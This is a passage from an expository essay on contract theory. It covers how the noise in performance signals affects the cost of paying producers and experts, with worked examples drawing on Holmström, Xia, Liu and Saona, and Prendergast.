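But for paying a producer, the revealing measure is always at least as good. Call the outcomes A, B and C. A contract that pays 1 when the excluding measure rules out C pays an average of 0.5 if the outcome is A or B and nothing if it is C. The firm can get the same averages by paying 1 when the revealing measure shows A or B. A contract that pays 1 when the excluding measure rules out either B or C pays an average of 1 if the outcome is A and 0.5 otherwise. The firm can match this by paying 1 when the revealing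 measure shows A or is blank.

One of these contracts pays nothing for the blank reading, and the other pays 1. A garbling would have to turn the blank into readings of the excluding measure in a single way that worked for every possible use. A principal only has to choose one payment for each reading, so she can treat the blank differently in each contract. For the same reason, the zonotope order gives the right ranking for any decision with two options.

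If no reading of a signal is redundant, meaning that no column of its table is a combination of the others, then the signal dominates the same signals under the conic span, zonotope and Blackwell orders. Every informative signal with two states and two readings meets this condition, so a firm paying producers on signals of that size gains nothing from the newer orders.

### From likelihood ratios to geometry

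These orders follow a series of earlier attempts to define what makes a measure good for incentives. Holmström's informativeness principle (1979) compares a measure with a larger one that contains it. In 1982, he called it an open question whether two signals could be ranked in agency problems when neither is sufficient for the other in Blackwell's sense.

Kim (1995) compares measures by how widely their likelihood ratios are spread. In Xia's example, a reading's likelihood ratio is its probability if the outcome is left divided by its probability if the outcome is right. The 70% measure has ratios of 2.33 and 0.43, which occur 30% and 70% of the time when the outcome is right. The graded measure has ratios of 4, 1.5, 0.67 and 0.25, which occur 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time when the outcome is right. Weighted by these probabilities, each measure's ratios average 1.

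The graded measure's ratios are a mean-preserving spread of the other two measures' ratios, meaning they are more dispersed around the same average. For example, merging its ratios of 4 and 1.5 gives the 70% measure's 2.33, and merging its other two gives 0.43. The half-blank measure's ratios of 4 and 0.25 are more extreme than the 70% measure's, but half the time its ratio is exactly 1. Neither measure's ratios are a spread of the other's, so Kim's criterion doesn't rank these two either.

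Chen (2025), in *Ranking Statistical Experiments via the Linear Convex Order*, extended the idea to more states. With several states, a posterior is a list of probabilities, which can be turned into a single number by giving each state a weight and adding up the weighted probabilities. One signal ranks above another in the linear convex order if its numbers are at least as spread out for every choice of weights. Blackwell's order is stricter because it requires the lists themselves to be more spread out. Chen argues that the new order is easier to work with and ranks more of the pairs where one signal intuitively seems more informative.

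Xia points out that this is the zonotope order in another form, and that Chen had independently applied it to the cost of incentives. Chen's result covers agents who can choose any probabilities for the outcomes at a smooth, convex cost. Xia's also covers the older models, where an agent chooses from a fixed list of actions or a single level of effort. Xia starts from the payoffs a signal can create, so the three orders differ only in whether payments are unrestricted, non-negative, or both non-negative and capped.

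### When adding noise helps

All of these results require the agent's attitude to risk to be the same whatever action he takes. Gjesdal (1982) showed that without this condition even Blackwell's order can rank signals wrongly. In his example, as Xia describes it, the principal has no information about the agent's work, and random pay makes both sides better off.

Suppose work costs an agent 200, and he doesn't mind risk when he works but dislikes it when he is idle. If the firm pays a flat 1,000, he keeps 800 by working and 1,000 by shirking, so he shirks. Suppose the firm instead tosses a coin and pays 2,000 for heads and nothing for tails. If he works, he values the gamble at 1,000 and is left with 800 after his costs. If he would value it at only 700 when idle, he prefers to work. The coin toss contains no information about effort, but it can motivate him to work because the risk reduces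 the value of his pay only if he shirks.

The noisier signal has an advantage only if the contract can't include a lottery. If it can, a principal with the less noisy signal can randomize the payments herself and reproduce anything the noisier signal would allow. Xia's condition allows some interaction between effort and money. For example, it covers the common model in which an agent's dislike of risk doesn't change with wealth and effort costs him a sum of money.

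### The same signals for an expert

Xia (2025) defines the indirect cost order, which ranks signals by how much it costs to pay an expert on them. One signal ranks above another if paying on it costs no more for every investigation, every prior and every cost function Xia allows. Xia assumes that the expert is risk-neutral and has limited liability.

His Proposition 3 states that a signal higher in the conic span order is also higher in the indirect cost order. Suppose the firm in the product example had a half-blank sales signal, with the same table as the half-blank measure of the worker's project. It could get the consultant's 90% accurate study by paying 5.33 when her report agrees with a reading that isn't blank, at an average cost of 1.97. This is less than the 2.64 it pays with the 70% signal, and the same as it pays with all four grades of sales. As before, a cap on payments can change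 the ranking. If the firm cannot pay more than 5, the half-blank signal no longer works, the four grades cost 2.14, and the 70% signal still costs 2.64.

For producers, the conic span order gives the complete ranking. For experts, Xia finds pairs of signals where one is always cheaper even though the conic span order does not rank them. The tables below show the signals in his main example, with our labels.

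| State | Weak sales | Strong sales | Poor survey | Good survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprofitable | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Profitable | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Customers in the survey rate 80% of profitable products as good, but also half of the unprofitable ones. A good survey is therefore weaker evidence of profitability than strong sales are, with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 compared with 2.33. But a poor survey is slightly stronger evidence of failure than weak sales are. It is 0.4 times as likely for a profitable product as for an unprofitable one, while weak sales are 0.43 times as likely. Since each signal gives stronger evidence in one direction, neither is a garbling of the other.

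Either signal can be the cheaper one for paying a producer, depending on which state the work brings about. Suppose the tables describe two tests of a machine, with "sound" and "faulty" replacing "unprofitable" and "profitable". The balanced test has the error rates of the sales data and passes 70% of sound machines and 30% of faulty ones. The strict test has the error rates of the survey and passes 50% of sound machines and 20% of faulty ones. If a mechanic's work is enough to make the machine sound, and the firm must make a sound machine worth 2 more to him than a faulty one, it pays him 3.5 on average with the balanced test and 3.33 with the strict one. If the work instead makes the bottom-row state certain, such as by making a product profitable, the firm pays 5.33 on average with the survey's error rates and 3.5 with those of the sales data.

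If an inspector learns only whether the machine is faulty, it always costs less to pay the inspector on the balanced test. Likewise, the firm should always pay its consultant on sales, not on the survey.

### What a unit of incentive costs

The expert's incentive in a given state is how much more a correct report earns than a wrong one, averaged over the signal's errors. An investigation needs the same incentive whichever signal is used, but the signal changes how much a wrong report earns. Xia compares this part of the expert's rent. With two states and two signal readings, the cheapest contract pays only if the report and the signal agree, so a wrong report earns something only when the signal is also wrong.

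The likelihood ratio of a reading is its probability if the product is profitable divided by its probability if the product is unprofitable. Let ℓ₁ be the ratio for the reading that points to "unprofitable", and ℓ₂ the ratio for the reading that points to "profitable". Suppose the firm wants one unit of incentive in the unprofitable state and none in the profitable one. Let r₁ be what the wrong report earns if the product is unprofitable, and r₂ what it earns if the product is profitable.

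The report "profitable" earns r₁ in the unprofitable state. In the profitable state, both reports must earn the same, so it earns r₂. The firm pays for this report only after the reading that points the same way, so its two averages must be in the ratio ℓ₂, which gives r₂ = ℓ₂r₁. The report "unprofitable" earns 1 + r₁ in the unprofitable state and r₂ in the profitable one, so r₂ = ℓ₁(1 + r₁). Solving these equations gives

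r₁ = ℓ₁/(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) and r₂ = 1/(1/ℓ₁ − 1/ℓ₂).

For a unit of incentive in the profitable state, the same steps give r₁ = 1/(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) and r₂ = ℓ₁/(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁). The table shows the amounts for both signals. (In one sentence, Xia's text attaches the amounts for sales in the first row to the profitable state, but his own formulas give the values below.)

| One unit of incentive in this state | Signal | Wrong report earns, if unprofitable | Wrong report earns, if profitable |
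|---|---|---|---|
| Unprofitable | Sales | 0.225 | 0.525 |
| Unprofitable | Survey | 0.333 | 0.533 |
| Profitable | Sales | 0.525 | 0.225 |
| Profitable | Survey | 0.833 | 0.333 |

Paying on sales costs less in every comparison. A firm that needs incentives in both states can add the amounts for each, so paying on sales still costs less for any combination of incentives and any prior.

To get the expert to run the 90% accurate study, the firm must pay 1.6 more on average for a correct report than for a wrong one, whether or not the product is profitable. If the firm pays on sales, the expert earns an average of 1.2 for a wrong report in either state, as in the last section. If it pays on the survey, the expert earns an average of 1.87 for a wrong report when the product is unprofitable and 1.39 when it is profitable, because the firm has to pay 6.93 for correctly predicting a poor survey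 and 3.73 for correctly predicting a good one. The firm's average payment with the survey is 3.07, which is 16% more than with sales.

A bad survey is stronger evidence of failure, but this doesn't save the firm money because it can't pay the consultant only for reporting "unprofitable" when the survey is bad. If it did, she would always report "unprofitable". The firm must also pay her for reporting "profitable" when the survey is good, and half of the unprofitable products get a good survey. A mechanic makes no report, so the firm can pay only on the more informative reading.

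### The ranking for two readings

Xia's Proposition 4 turns these formulas into a test. With two states and two readings, a signal with ratios ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ is always at least as cheap for experts as one with ratios ℓ₁′ and ℓ₂′ if and only if

ℓ₂ − ℓ₁ ≥ ℓ₂′ − ℓ₁′

1/ℓ₁ − 1/ℓ₂ ≥ 1/ℓ₁′ − 1/ℓ₂′.

The difference ℓ₂ − ℓ₁ is how much incentive the firm gets in the profitable state for each unit a wrong report earns in the unprofitable state. It is 1.90 for sales and 1.20 for the survey. The difference between the reciprocals, 1/ℓ₁ − 1/ℓ₂, is how much incentive the firm gets in the unprofitable state for each unit a wrong report earns in the profitable state. It is slightly higher for sales, at 1.905 against 1.875 for the survey. The remaining amount, ℓ₁/(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁), does not need a separate comparison, because it is never higher for a signal that is at least as high on both differences.

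Because the margin is narrow, small errors in the tables could matter. If 81% of profitable products got a good survey instead of 80%, the survey's second difference would rise to 2.01 and neither signal would always be cheaper. Suppose the product is 95% likely to succeed, and the investigation needs 19 units of incentive in the unprofitable state and 1 in the profitable state. The expert would then earn an average of 9.93 for a wrong report if paid on sales, and 9.58 if paid on the survey. But for the 90% accurate study at even odds, sales would still be cheaper.

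The test can also favour a signal that misses many successes. Suppose a panel of reviewers never recommends an unprofitable product, but recommends only half of the profitable ones. A recommendation then proves profitability, so ℓ₂ is infinite, while ℓ₁ is 0.5. The second difference is 2, compared with 1.90 for sales, so the panel is always cheaper for experts. The firm would pay 1.84 on average for the 90% accurate study instead of 2.64. For experts, the panel is cheaper than sales as long as it recommends at least 47.5% of profitable products. It would have to recommend 57.1% of them to be at least as good for every producer too.

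Proposition 4 covers investigations with any number of findings, but only signals with two readings about two states. For signals with more readings or states, Xia's September 2025 version gives the conic span order as a sufficient condition, but no complete ranking. The reports that earn nothing after a given reading can then change with the investigation, so the firm can't simply add up the cost of the incentives in each state. If neither signal is above the other in the conic span order, a firm that knows the expert's cost function can still use the linear program from the last section to calculate the cheapest contract on each signal for the investigation it wants.

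## What does noise cost when the agent dislikes risk?

If the consultant is risk-neutral and can pay fines, noisier sales data only increase how much she stands to gain or lose under the contract. A consultant who dislikes risk wants extra pay for bearing it, so noise costs the firm money even if there is no limit on fines. Economists first worked out this cost for producers, and most of what they know about it still concerns producers.

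### Pay that follows the evidence

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, derived the condition that the best contract for a risk-averse producer must meet. The simplest version has a risk-neutral principal and an agent who either works or shirks. Let L(x) be how many times more probable the result x is if the agent shirks than if he works, s(x) his pay after that result, and u′ the value to him of one more unit of pay. Then

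1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − L(x)].

The left side is what it costs the principal to make the agent slightly happier, and it rises with the agent's pay. The constants λ and μ are positive and just large enough to make him accept the job and work. If μ were zero, he would get the same pay after every result and carry no risk. Because μ is positive, he gets more than this flat amount after results that are more likely if he works, and less after results that are more likely if he shirks.

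Holmström's example is a repairman whose effort, a, is the average time until a machine breaks down. Effort costs him a², and he values pay of w at 2√w. The machine earns the firm 1 per unit of time and is equally likely to fail at any moment. When effort can take any value, the term in brackets becomes (x − a)/a², where x is how long the machine lasted. With λ = 1/2, the best contract gets an effort of 1/2 and pays

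s(x) = (1/4 + x/2)².

The repairman gets 1/16 if the machine fails at once, 1/4 if it lasts the average time of 0.5, and 25/16 if it lasts until 2. His pay averages 5/16, but he would be just as happy with a guaranteed 1/4, so the risk premium is 1/16. If the firm could observe effort, the best contract with the same λ would pay a flat 1/4 and require an effort of 1. The noise therefore halves the repairman's effort and makes the firm pay the premium.

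The firm knows how hard the repairman worked because it wrote the contract and can calculate that 1/2 was his best choice. An early breakdown must therefore be bad luck, but the firm still cuts his pay. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) calls it surprising that the best contract looks as if the principal were drawing inferences when there is nothing left to infer. The repairman works only because early breakdowns cost him money, so the firm has to cut his pay after one even though it knows he did nothing wrong.

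Stole (1993), in *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts*, points out that the firm must commit to the risky pay. Once the repairman has done his work, the firm could offer him a guaranteed 0.28 instead of pay that averages 0.31. Both would gain, since he values the risky pay at only 0.25. But if he expects that offer, he has no reason to work.

### When an extra measure has value

Suppose the machine has another component that the repairman cannot affect, which also lasts 0.5 on average. The machine stops when either component fails, so it now lasts 0.25 on average. Holmström's formulas give the cheapest pay that keeps the repairman's effort at 1/2 and his satisfaction from pay the same.

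| What the firm observes | Pay | Average pay | Risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when the machine stopped | 4x² | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Also which component failed | x² if it was his, (x + 1/2)² if it was the other | 0.375 | 0.125 |

Finding out which component failed halves the risk premium. The repairman earns more if the other component failed. Even then, his pay still rises with x, because a long run shows that his own component was holding up.

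Under Holmström's informativeness principle, the principal can use an extra measure to improve the contract if and only if it adds information about the agent's action to what the existing measure provides. In the formula, this means L must vary with the extra measure when x stays the same. Steven Shavell independently proved that informative measures have value.

Insurance deductibles illustrate the other half of the principle. If locking the door makes a burglary less likely but doesn't affect how much a burglar takes, the size of the loss carries no information about the policyholder's care. The best policy from a risk-neutral insurer then has a fixed deductible for any burglary and covers the rest. For the same reason, the principal gains nothing by making the agent's pay depend on a coin toss, except in cases like Gjesdal's, where the agent's attitude to risk depends on whether he works.

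Even a very noisy measure can be worth using, because the principal chooses how much pay to attach to it. Halving a small bet halves the incentive it provides but cuts the risk premium to about a quarter, so a small enough bet always gains more than it costs. This assumes that the measure is free, and Holmström notes that the principle does not establish how valuable a measure is. If collecting it is expensive, the principal can collect it only after bad results, which preserves some of its value.

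The principle has influenced debates about executive pay. If an executive's results depend partly on the economy, the board can use the results of similar firms to estimate some of that luck and remove it from pay. Holmström accepts this argument but has reservations, because an oil executive whose pay ignored oil prices might invest badly.

### The assumption behind the principle

Holmström's proof uses a shortcut called the first-order approach. It checks only that the agent does not want to work slightly more or slightly less, not that he prefers the chosen effort to every alternative. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, show what can go wrong when the agent is really tempted by an effort level far from the chosen one.

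In one of their examples, a manager can invest in a sound project, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a pet project that will probably fail. A record of his hours in the office helps to detect shirking. But if he is tempted by the pet project rather than by shirking, he will be at his desk all day, and paying him based on the record achieves nothing. The firm would need to audit what he invested in.

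Chaigneau and colleagues found a case in which a measure has no value even though it helps to detect every alternative action, a property they call global informativeness. In a labelled version of their example, a worker can do a job properly, at a cost of 1, or skip either the design or the testing, both at no cost. An inspection gives a reading of A or B.

| What the worker does | High output, A | High output, B | Low output, A | Low output, B |
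|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole job | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Skips design | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| Skips testing | 1/8 | 1/4 | 5/16 | 5/16 |

After high output, a reading of B is evidence against skipping design. Paying more for B and less for A makes skipping design less attractive, but it makes skipping testing more attractive by the same amount. The cheapest contract therefore ignores the inspection and pays only on output. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that this happens only when the two temptations balance exactly. For almost any other probabilities or effort costs, a globally informative measure has value, so the principle still holds in a slightly weaker form.

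### Rare, severe penalties

In the 1970s, James Mirrlees found a case in which noise costs almost nothing. Suppose a worker's measured output is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 if he works or 0 if he shirks. Working lowers his utility by one unit. The firm pays a fixed wage but imposes a penalty if output falls below a cut-off. The table shows the smallest penalty, in units of utility, that makes him work.

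| Cut-off | Chance of a penalty if he works | Chance if he shirks | Penalty | Average loss if he works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 50% | 2.9 | 0.46 |
| −1 | 2.3% | 16% | 7.4 | 0.17 |
| −2 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 47 | 0.063 |
| −3 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 759 | 0.024 |

If a worker does his job, the firm has to compensate him only for the average loss in the last column. The firm can make this loss as small as it likes by lowering the cut-off and raising the penalty, so its costs approach what it would pay if it could watch him. The scheme works because extremely low output is very strong evidence of shirking when the noise is normally distributed. Output below −3 is about 43 times as likely from a worker who shirks as from one who works, compared with about three times for output below 0.

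The scheme needs unlimited penalties. The repairman who values pay at 2√w can never be worse off than with no pay, so the firm cannot threaten him with a loss of 759. The worker and the firm must also agree about events that happen three times in 100,000, and the noise must be normal that far out. If the noise had a Laplace distribution with the same variance, a bad result would be at most 4.1 times as likely after shirking as without it. The average loss then could not fall below 0.32, however severe the penalty.

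Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic because the worker in it can only choose his effort once, without seeing how things are going. A salesperson with a monthly target, by contrast, can see halfway through the month that she has already met it or has no chance of doing so, and can save further sales for the next month. Paying her the same amount for each sale avoids this, because her reward for one more sale doesn't depend on how many she has already made. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1987 that this kind of contract is best if the agent can adjust effort as results come in, bears the cost of effort in money, and has exponential utility, meaning that wealth does not change the agent's dislike of risk.

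### The bonus rate in the linear model

Their result led to a much simpler model. The measure is x = e + noise, where e is effort and the noise is normal with variance σ². Effort costs the agent e²/2, and each unit of effort is worth 1 to the principal. Pay is a fixed sum plus αx, so its variance is α²σ². An agent with risk aversion r requires a premium of rα²σ²/2 for bearing this risk.

One more unit of effort earns the agent α and costs him e at the margin, so he chooses e = α. The surplus, which the two parties divide through the fixed sum, is the value of the effort minus its cost and the risk premium:

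α − α²/2 − rα²σ²/2.

Raising α slightly adds 1 − α − rσ²α per unit. Setting this to zero gives the best bonus rate,

α = 1/(1 + rσ²),

and the surplus is then half of α. The table uses r = 1.

| Variance of the noise | Bonus rate and effort | Cost of effort | Risk premium | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.1 |

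With a variance of 4, noise reduces the surplus from a possible 0.5 to 0.1. Only 0.08 of the loss is a risk premium. The other 0.32 is lost because the firm weakens the incentive and gets less work. If the firm kept the rate at 1, the risk premium would be 2 and the surplus would be −1.5.

Suppose the firm has another measure of the same effort, also with a variance of 4, and the errors of the two are independent. Their average has a variance of 2, so the bonus rate rises from 0.2 to 0.333 and the surplus from 0.1 to about 0.167. A measure of luck alone can help even more. If three quarters of the original variance comes from market conditions that the firm can observe, it can subtract them and reduce the variance to 1, which raises the surplus to 0.25. But adding an independent measure of effort with a variance of 100 to the original raises the surplus only from 0.1 to 0.103. The added measure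 has value, as the informativeness principle requires, but the firm would pay on it at a rate of just 0.008.

### Do noisier measures go with weaker incentives?

The formula predicts that employers will offer weaker incentives where results are noisier. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) collected the studies that tested this. Eleven concerned executives, and most of these compared the share of the firm that executives held with the volatility of its returns. Of the eleven, three found the predicted negative relationship, three found a positive one and five found none. All three studies of sharecroppers found that farmers kept a larger share of the crop where yields or profits varied more. Firms were also more likely to franchise their shops in riskier settings, although franchisees have much stronger incentives than the managers of company-owned shops.

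Prendergast's explanation is that uncertainty also changes who makes the decisions. A construction company that knows Canada well can tell its project manager there what to do, check that he does it and pay him a salary. If it has little idea how to run a project in Armenia, it leaves the decisions to the manager there and ties his pay to the project's profits, since it has no better way to guide him. His pay depends more on results than the Canadian manager's does, even though his results are noisier. Studies that do not record how much freedom each manager has will miss this effect.

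The effect depends on having a good measure of results. If the Armenian manager can also falsify the accounts more easily, the company has less reason to pay on profits, and the negative relationship can return. This fits Prendergast's evidence fairly well. The positive relationship is clearest for sharecroppers and franchisees, and a crop is harder to falsify than a company's accounts.

Another possibility is that people who mind risk less choose riskier work. The bonus rate depends on r times σ², so a worker with r = 1 and a variance of 1 gets the same rate as one with r = 0.25 and a variance of 4. Data on noise but not on workers' attitudes to risk would then show no relationship between noise and bonus rates, even if every employer followed the formula.

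In the linear model, noise has no effect on effort at a given bonus rate, because the agent chooses e = α whatever σ² is. Expectancy theory, from psychology, predicts that people try less hard when the measure is noisier. Experimenters can test these predictions in a laboratory, where they set the noise themselves. Sloof and van Praag (2008), in *Performance measurement, expectancy and agency theory*, had people do real work for pay and found that changing the distribution of the noise did not change effort. Sloof and van Praag (2010), in *The effect of noise in a performance measure on work motivation*, again used real work, but found that people worked significantly harder when the noise was large than when it was small.

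Working harder when pay is noisier goes against expectancy theory, but standard agency theory can explain it if risk raises the marginal value of money. A worker with square-root utility who is sure to earn 1 values a little extra pay at 0.5 per unit. If noise makes his earnings either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances, he values it at 0.69 per unit on average, so he has more reason to work. This effect does not arise with exponential utility and a monetary cost of effort.

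Corgnet and Hernán-González, in *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, let some participants act as principals and choose the contracts. When output was noisier, the principals raised fixed pay and lowered performance pay, as the theory predicts. But the agents then produced substantially more than in the less noisy setting. They may have worked harder to guard against bad luck or to reciprocate the higher fixed pay. The laboratory evidence therefore supports the formula more strongly on how principals set bonuses than on how hard agents work. None of these studies paid experts for finding something out.

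### Experts who dislike risk

Risk aversion can undermine an expert's honesty as well as her effort. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives an example with the Brier score, paid at 100 per point. An analyst believes that a project has a 75% chance of success. If she reports 75%, she gets 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. If she reports 50%, she gets 75 either way, which she will prefer if she dislikes risk enough.

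Liu and Saona's analyst has exponential utility, so she minimizes the average of e^(−rz), where z is her pay. For any fixed report, this average is linear in her belief, so the picture of a curve and its tangents still describes every proper scoring rule, with e^(−rz) in place of each payment z and the curve turned upside down. For example, if payments lie between 0 and 1 and r is 1, the Brier scores of 0.19 and 0.99 for a report of 90% become payments of 0.13 and 0.98.

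The firm has to know r to make this correction. Liu and Saona prove that a rule that is proper for every degree of risk aversion can do little more than the pay-if-correct contract, which pays a higher sum if the outcome the expert called more likely occurs and a lower sum otherwise. A firm that wants the probability itself can pay in lottery tickets, with the score setting the chance of winning a fixed prize. This works because everyone prefers a higher chance of the prize, whatever their attitude to risk.

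Lottery tickets also work with noisy sales data, but the incentive to do research becomes weak. At 70% accuracy, surrogate Brier scores lie between −0.75 and 1.75, so the firm can add 0.75 and divide by 2.5 to get a probability. Starting from even odds, a 90% accurate study then raises the consultant's chance of the prize by only 6.4 percentage points, compared with 16 points if the firm awards the same prize when the consultant's report agrees with the sales data.

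Liu and Saona then ask which rule gives the strongest incentive for research. The analyst can pay a fixed cost for a piece of evidence. The principal doesn't know this cost, but both parties know how the evidence could change the analyst's belief. The analyst then reports, and the principal pays her once the true state is known. Every payment must lie between 0 and 1, and the principal wants the analyst to do the research even if it is expensive.

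With two states, the best rule needs only two pairs of payments, one for reports above the prior and one for reports below it. The payments depend on the prior and on r, but not on how good the evidence is. When the prior is 50%, the analyst gets 1 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. The table shows the best rule when the prior probability of success is 20% and r is 1, next to a rule that pays only for correct predictions and leaves an idle analyst indifferent between the two reports.

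| Rule | "More likely than 20%": success / failure | "Less likely than 20%": success / failure | Highest research cost it can motivate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Saona's | 1 / 0.64 | 0 / 1 | 0.295 |
| Correct predictions only | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0.17 | 0.156 |

The last column assumes that the research reveals the truth. A risk-neutral analyst would do the research at a cost of up to 0.2 under the equivalent of either rule. But under Liu and Saona's rule, a risk-averse analyst who does the research is certain to receive 1, so the research removes her risk and raises her average pay. The principal then pays the maximum every time, because the rule maximizes the incentive under the cap regardless of expense.

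Risk aversion can therefore help the principal, up to a point. In another example, with even odds and research that is right 75% of the time, a risk-neutral analyst will accept a cost of up to 0.25. The limit rises slightly to 0.263 at r = 0.69, but falls towards zero as r grows further.

Liu and Saona assume that the state is contractible, but the same calculation works if the sales reading takes its place. As before, the 90% accurate research costs c = 1,000, and with 70% accurate sales data it raises the consultant's chance of agreeing with the data from 50% to 66%. With a bonus of b for agreement, research is worthwhile if

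e^(rc) × (0.34 + 0.66e^(−rb)) ≤ (1 + e^(−rb))/2.

The table describes her attitude to risk by the certain sum she values as much as a coin toss for 1,000 or nothing.

| Value of the coin toss | Smallest bonus that works |
|---|---|
| 500 (risk-neutral) | 6,250 |
| 488 | 6,130 |
| 475 | 6,420 |
| 463 | 7,510 |
| 456 | 9,190 |
| 452 or less | None |

A mildly risk-averse consultant needs a slightly smaller bonus than a risk-neutral one, because guessing is riskier than doing the research. As her risk aversion grows further, the required bonus rises quickly, until no bonus is large enough. As the bonus b grows, e^(−rb) approaches zero, and the condition for her to do the research becomes 0.34e^(rc) < 0.5. More money then adds almost nothing to the value she places on winning, and she still loses 34% of the time after doing the research. Fines do not help, because taking the same sum off every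 payment makes working and guessing worse in the same proportion.

A large enough bonus can always get a risk-neutral consultant to do the research, but no bonus can get a risk-averse one to do it once rc reaches −ln(1 − AQ). Noise makes that limit much lower. With a perfect signal, the firm can hire anyone who values the coin toss at more than about 317. At 60% accuracy it needs someone who values it at more than 478, and at 55% accuracy more than 490.

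## How does the contract change as the signal improves, and when is more measurement worth buying?

In the examples so far, the firm usually knew which study it wanted, and noise only changed the price. But if the price is high, the firm may settle for a less thorough study. Suppose the consultant can choose how accurate to be, and an accuracy of A = 2p − 1 costs her kA²/2, which is the cost curve from the section on the cheapest contract multiplied by k. The prior is even, and the advice is worth VA to the firm, which is zero for a guess and V for a perfect answer.

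### Asking for less

As before, the consultant stops where the last gain in accuracy is only just worth its cost, so to get accuracy A the firm must offer a bonus for agreement of

b = 2kA/Q,

and its average payment is kA/Q + kA². The firm keeps VA − kA/Q − kA². This is largest at

A = (V − k/Q)/(2k),

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. The table uses V = 3k.

| Signal's accuracy, q | A | Consultant's accuracy, p | Bonus | Average pay | Rent | Firm's profit |
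|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 2k | 2k | 1.5k | k |
| 83.3% | 0.75 | 87.5% | 2.25k | 1.69k | 1.41k | 0.56k |
| 75% | 0.5 | 75% | 2k | 1.25k | 1.13k | 0.25k |
| 66.7% | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the signal gets worse, the bonus first rises and then falls. With a noisier signal, the firm has to offer a larger bonus to get the same accuracy. But accuracy then costs the firm more, so it asks for less, which lowers the bonus. The bonus starts to fall once this second effect outweighs the first. The firm offers 2k both when its data are perfect and when they are right 75% of the time, so an outsider who sees only the bonus cannot tell how good the data are.

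When advice is more valuable, the bonus peaks at a lower signal accuracy. If V is 5k, the firm wants a perfect answer until the signal's accuracy drops to 66.7%, where the bonus reaches 6k. Below that accuracy, the firm lowers its target and the bonus falls.

Noise raised the consultant's rent when the study was fixed, but here it lowers her rent because she gets paid for less work. Both sides would therefore like better data. Noise now also reduces the total surplus, rather than only transferring money from the firm to the consultant. With perfect data, the research creates 3k of value at a cost of 0.5k, a surplus of 2.5k. With 75% accurate data, the consultant does a worse study and the surplus falls to 1.375k.

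The firm gives up altogether at 66.7% because it has to offer a bonus to get even the first small step above guessing. That step takes the consultant almost no effort, but a consultant who guesses still wins the bonus half the time. The first step therefore costs the firm k/Q per unit of accuracy, which at 66.7% is 3k, as much as the advice is worth.

### What better data are worth

With these formulas the firm's profit is kA², so the most it would pay for a better signal is the resulting increase in kA². Improving the data from 55% to 65% accuracy is worth nothing, because the firm would hire nobody in either case. At 75%, one more percentage point is worth about 0.04k, and near 100% it is worth half as much. Radner and Stiglitz found general conditions under which the first small amount of information has no positive marginal value, as Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022) mention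 in *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem*. A firm with poor data should therefore consider a large improvement even if a small one would be worth nothing.

Collecting several readings can improve the signal a lot. Suppose again that the research is all or nothing, costs c and makes the consultant right 90% of the time. With one 70% accurate reading, her rent is 3.125c. Now suppose the firm has sales data from three regions, each right 70% of the time, with unrelated errors.

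The obvious contract pays the consultant if her report matches the majority of the three readings. All three readings are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. This raises Q from 0.4 to 0.568 and lowers the rent, c/(AQ), to about 2.20c.

The firm does better by paying only if all three readings match the report. This happens 34.3% of the time after a correct report and 2.7% of the time after a wrong one. A consultant who does the research earns the bonus with probability 0.9 × 0.343 + 0.1 × 0.027 = 0.311, and one who guesses earns it with probability 0.185. The bonus must be c/(0.311 − 0.185), or about 7.9c, and the rent is what a guesser would earn, 0.185 × 7.9c = 1.46c.

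| Independent readings | Rent, majority match | Rent, unanimous match | Bonus for a unanimous match | How often an honest worker is paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.13c | 3.13c | 6.3c | 66% |
| 3 | 2.20c | 1.46c | 7.9c | 31% |
| 5 | 1.86c | 1.29c | 15.1c | 15% |
| 9 | 1.56c | 1.25c | 62c | 4% |

The majority contract wastes money by paying on two-to-one splits. A split in favour of the report is only 2.33 times as likely when the report is correct as when it is wrong, which makes it no better as evidence than a single reading. Three matching readings are 12.7 times as likely. More data cannot reduce the rent below 1.25c, the rent with a perfect signal, but nine readings come very close. The contract then pays nothing 96% of the time, so only a consultant who doesn't mind risk would accept it on these terms.

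If each reading costs the firm 0.2c, it should buy three. The second saves 1.31c in rent and the third 0.35c, but the fourth would save only 0.13c.

The firm can do better by buying the readings one at a time and stopping as soon as one contradicts the report, because the consultant has then lost the bonus. Under a three-reading contract, it buys the second reading only 66% of the time and the third 45% of the time, for an average of 2.1 readings. This lowers the expected cost of later readings enough that the firm should now plan for up to five. Rent and measurement together come to 1.81c, compared with 2.06c when the firm buys three readings at once.

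### Readings that share their errors

All these savings depend on independent errors. If the three regions use the same faulty sales system and always agree, three readings are worth no more than one, and the rent stays at 3.125c.

Partial dependence is more common. Suppose the regional figures measure how popular the product is at launch. Popularity matches long-run profitability 90% of the time, and each region measures popularity correctly 75% of the time, so each reading is still right about profitability 70% of the time. Three matching readings now leave a rent of 1.68c. Adding regions cannot reduce the rent below 1.56c, because they can at best establish the product's popularity. To reduce it further, the firm needs a different kind of measurement, such as customers' intentions to buy again.

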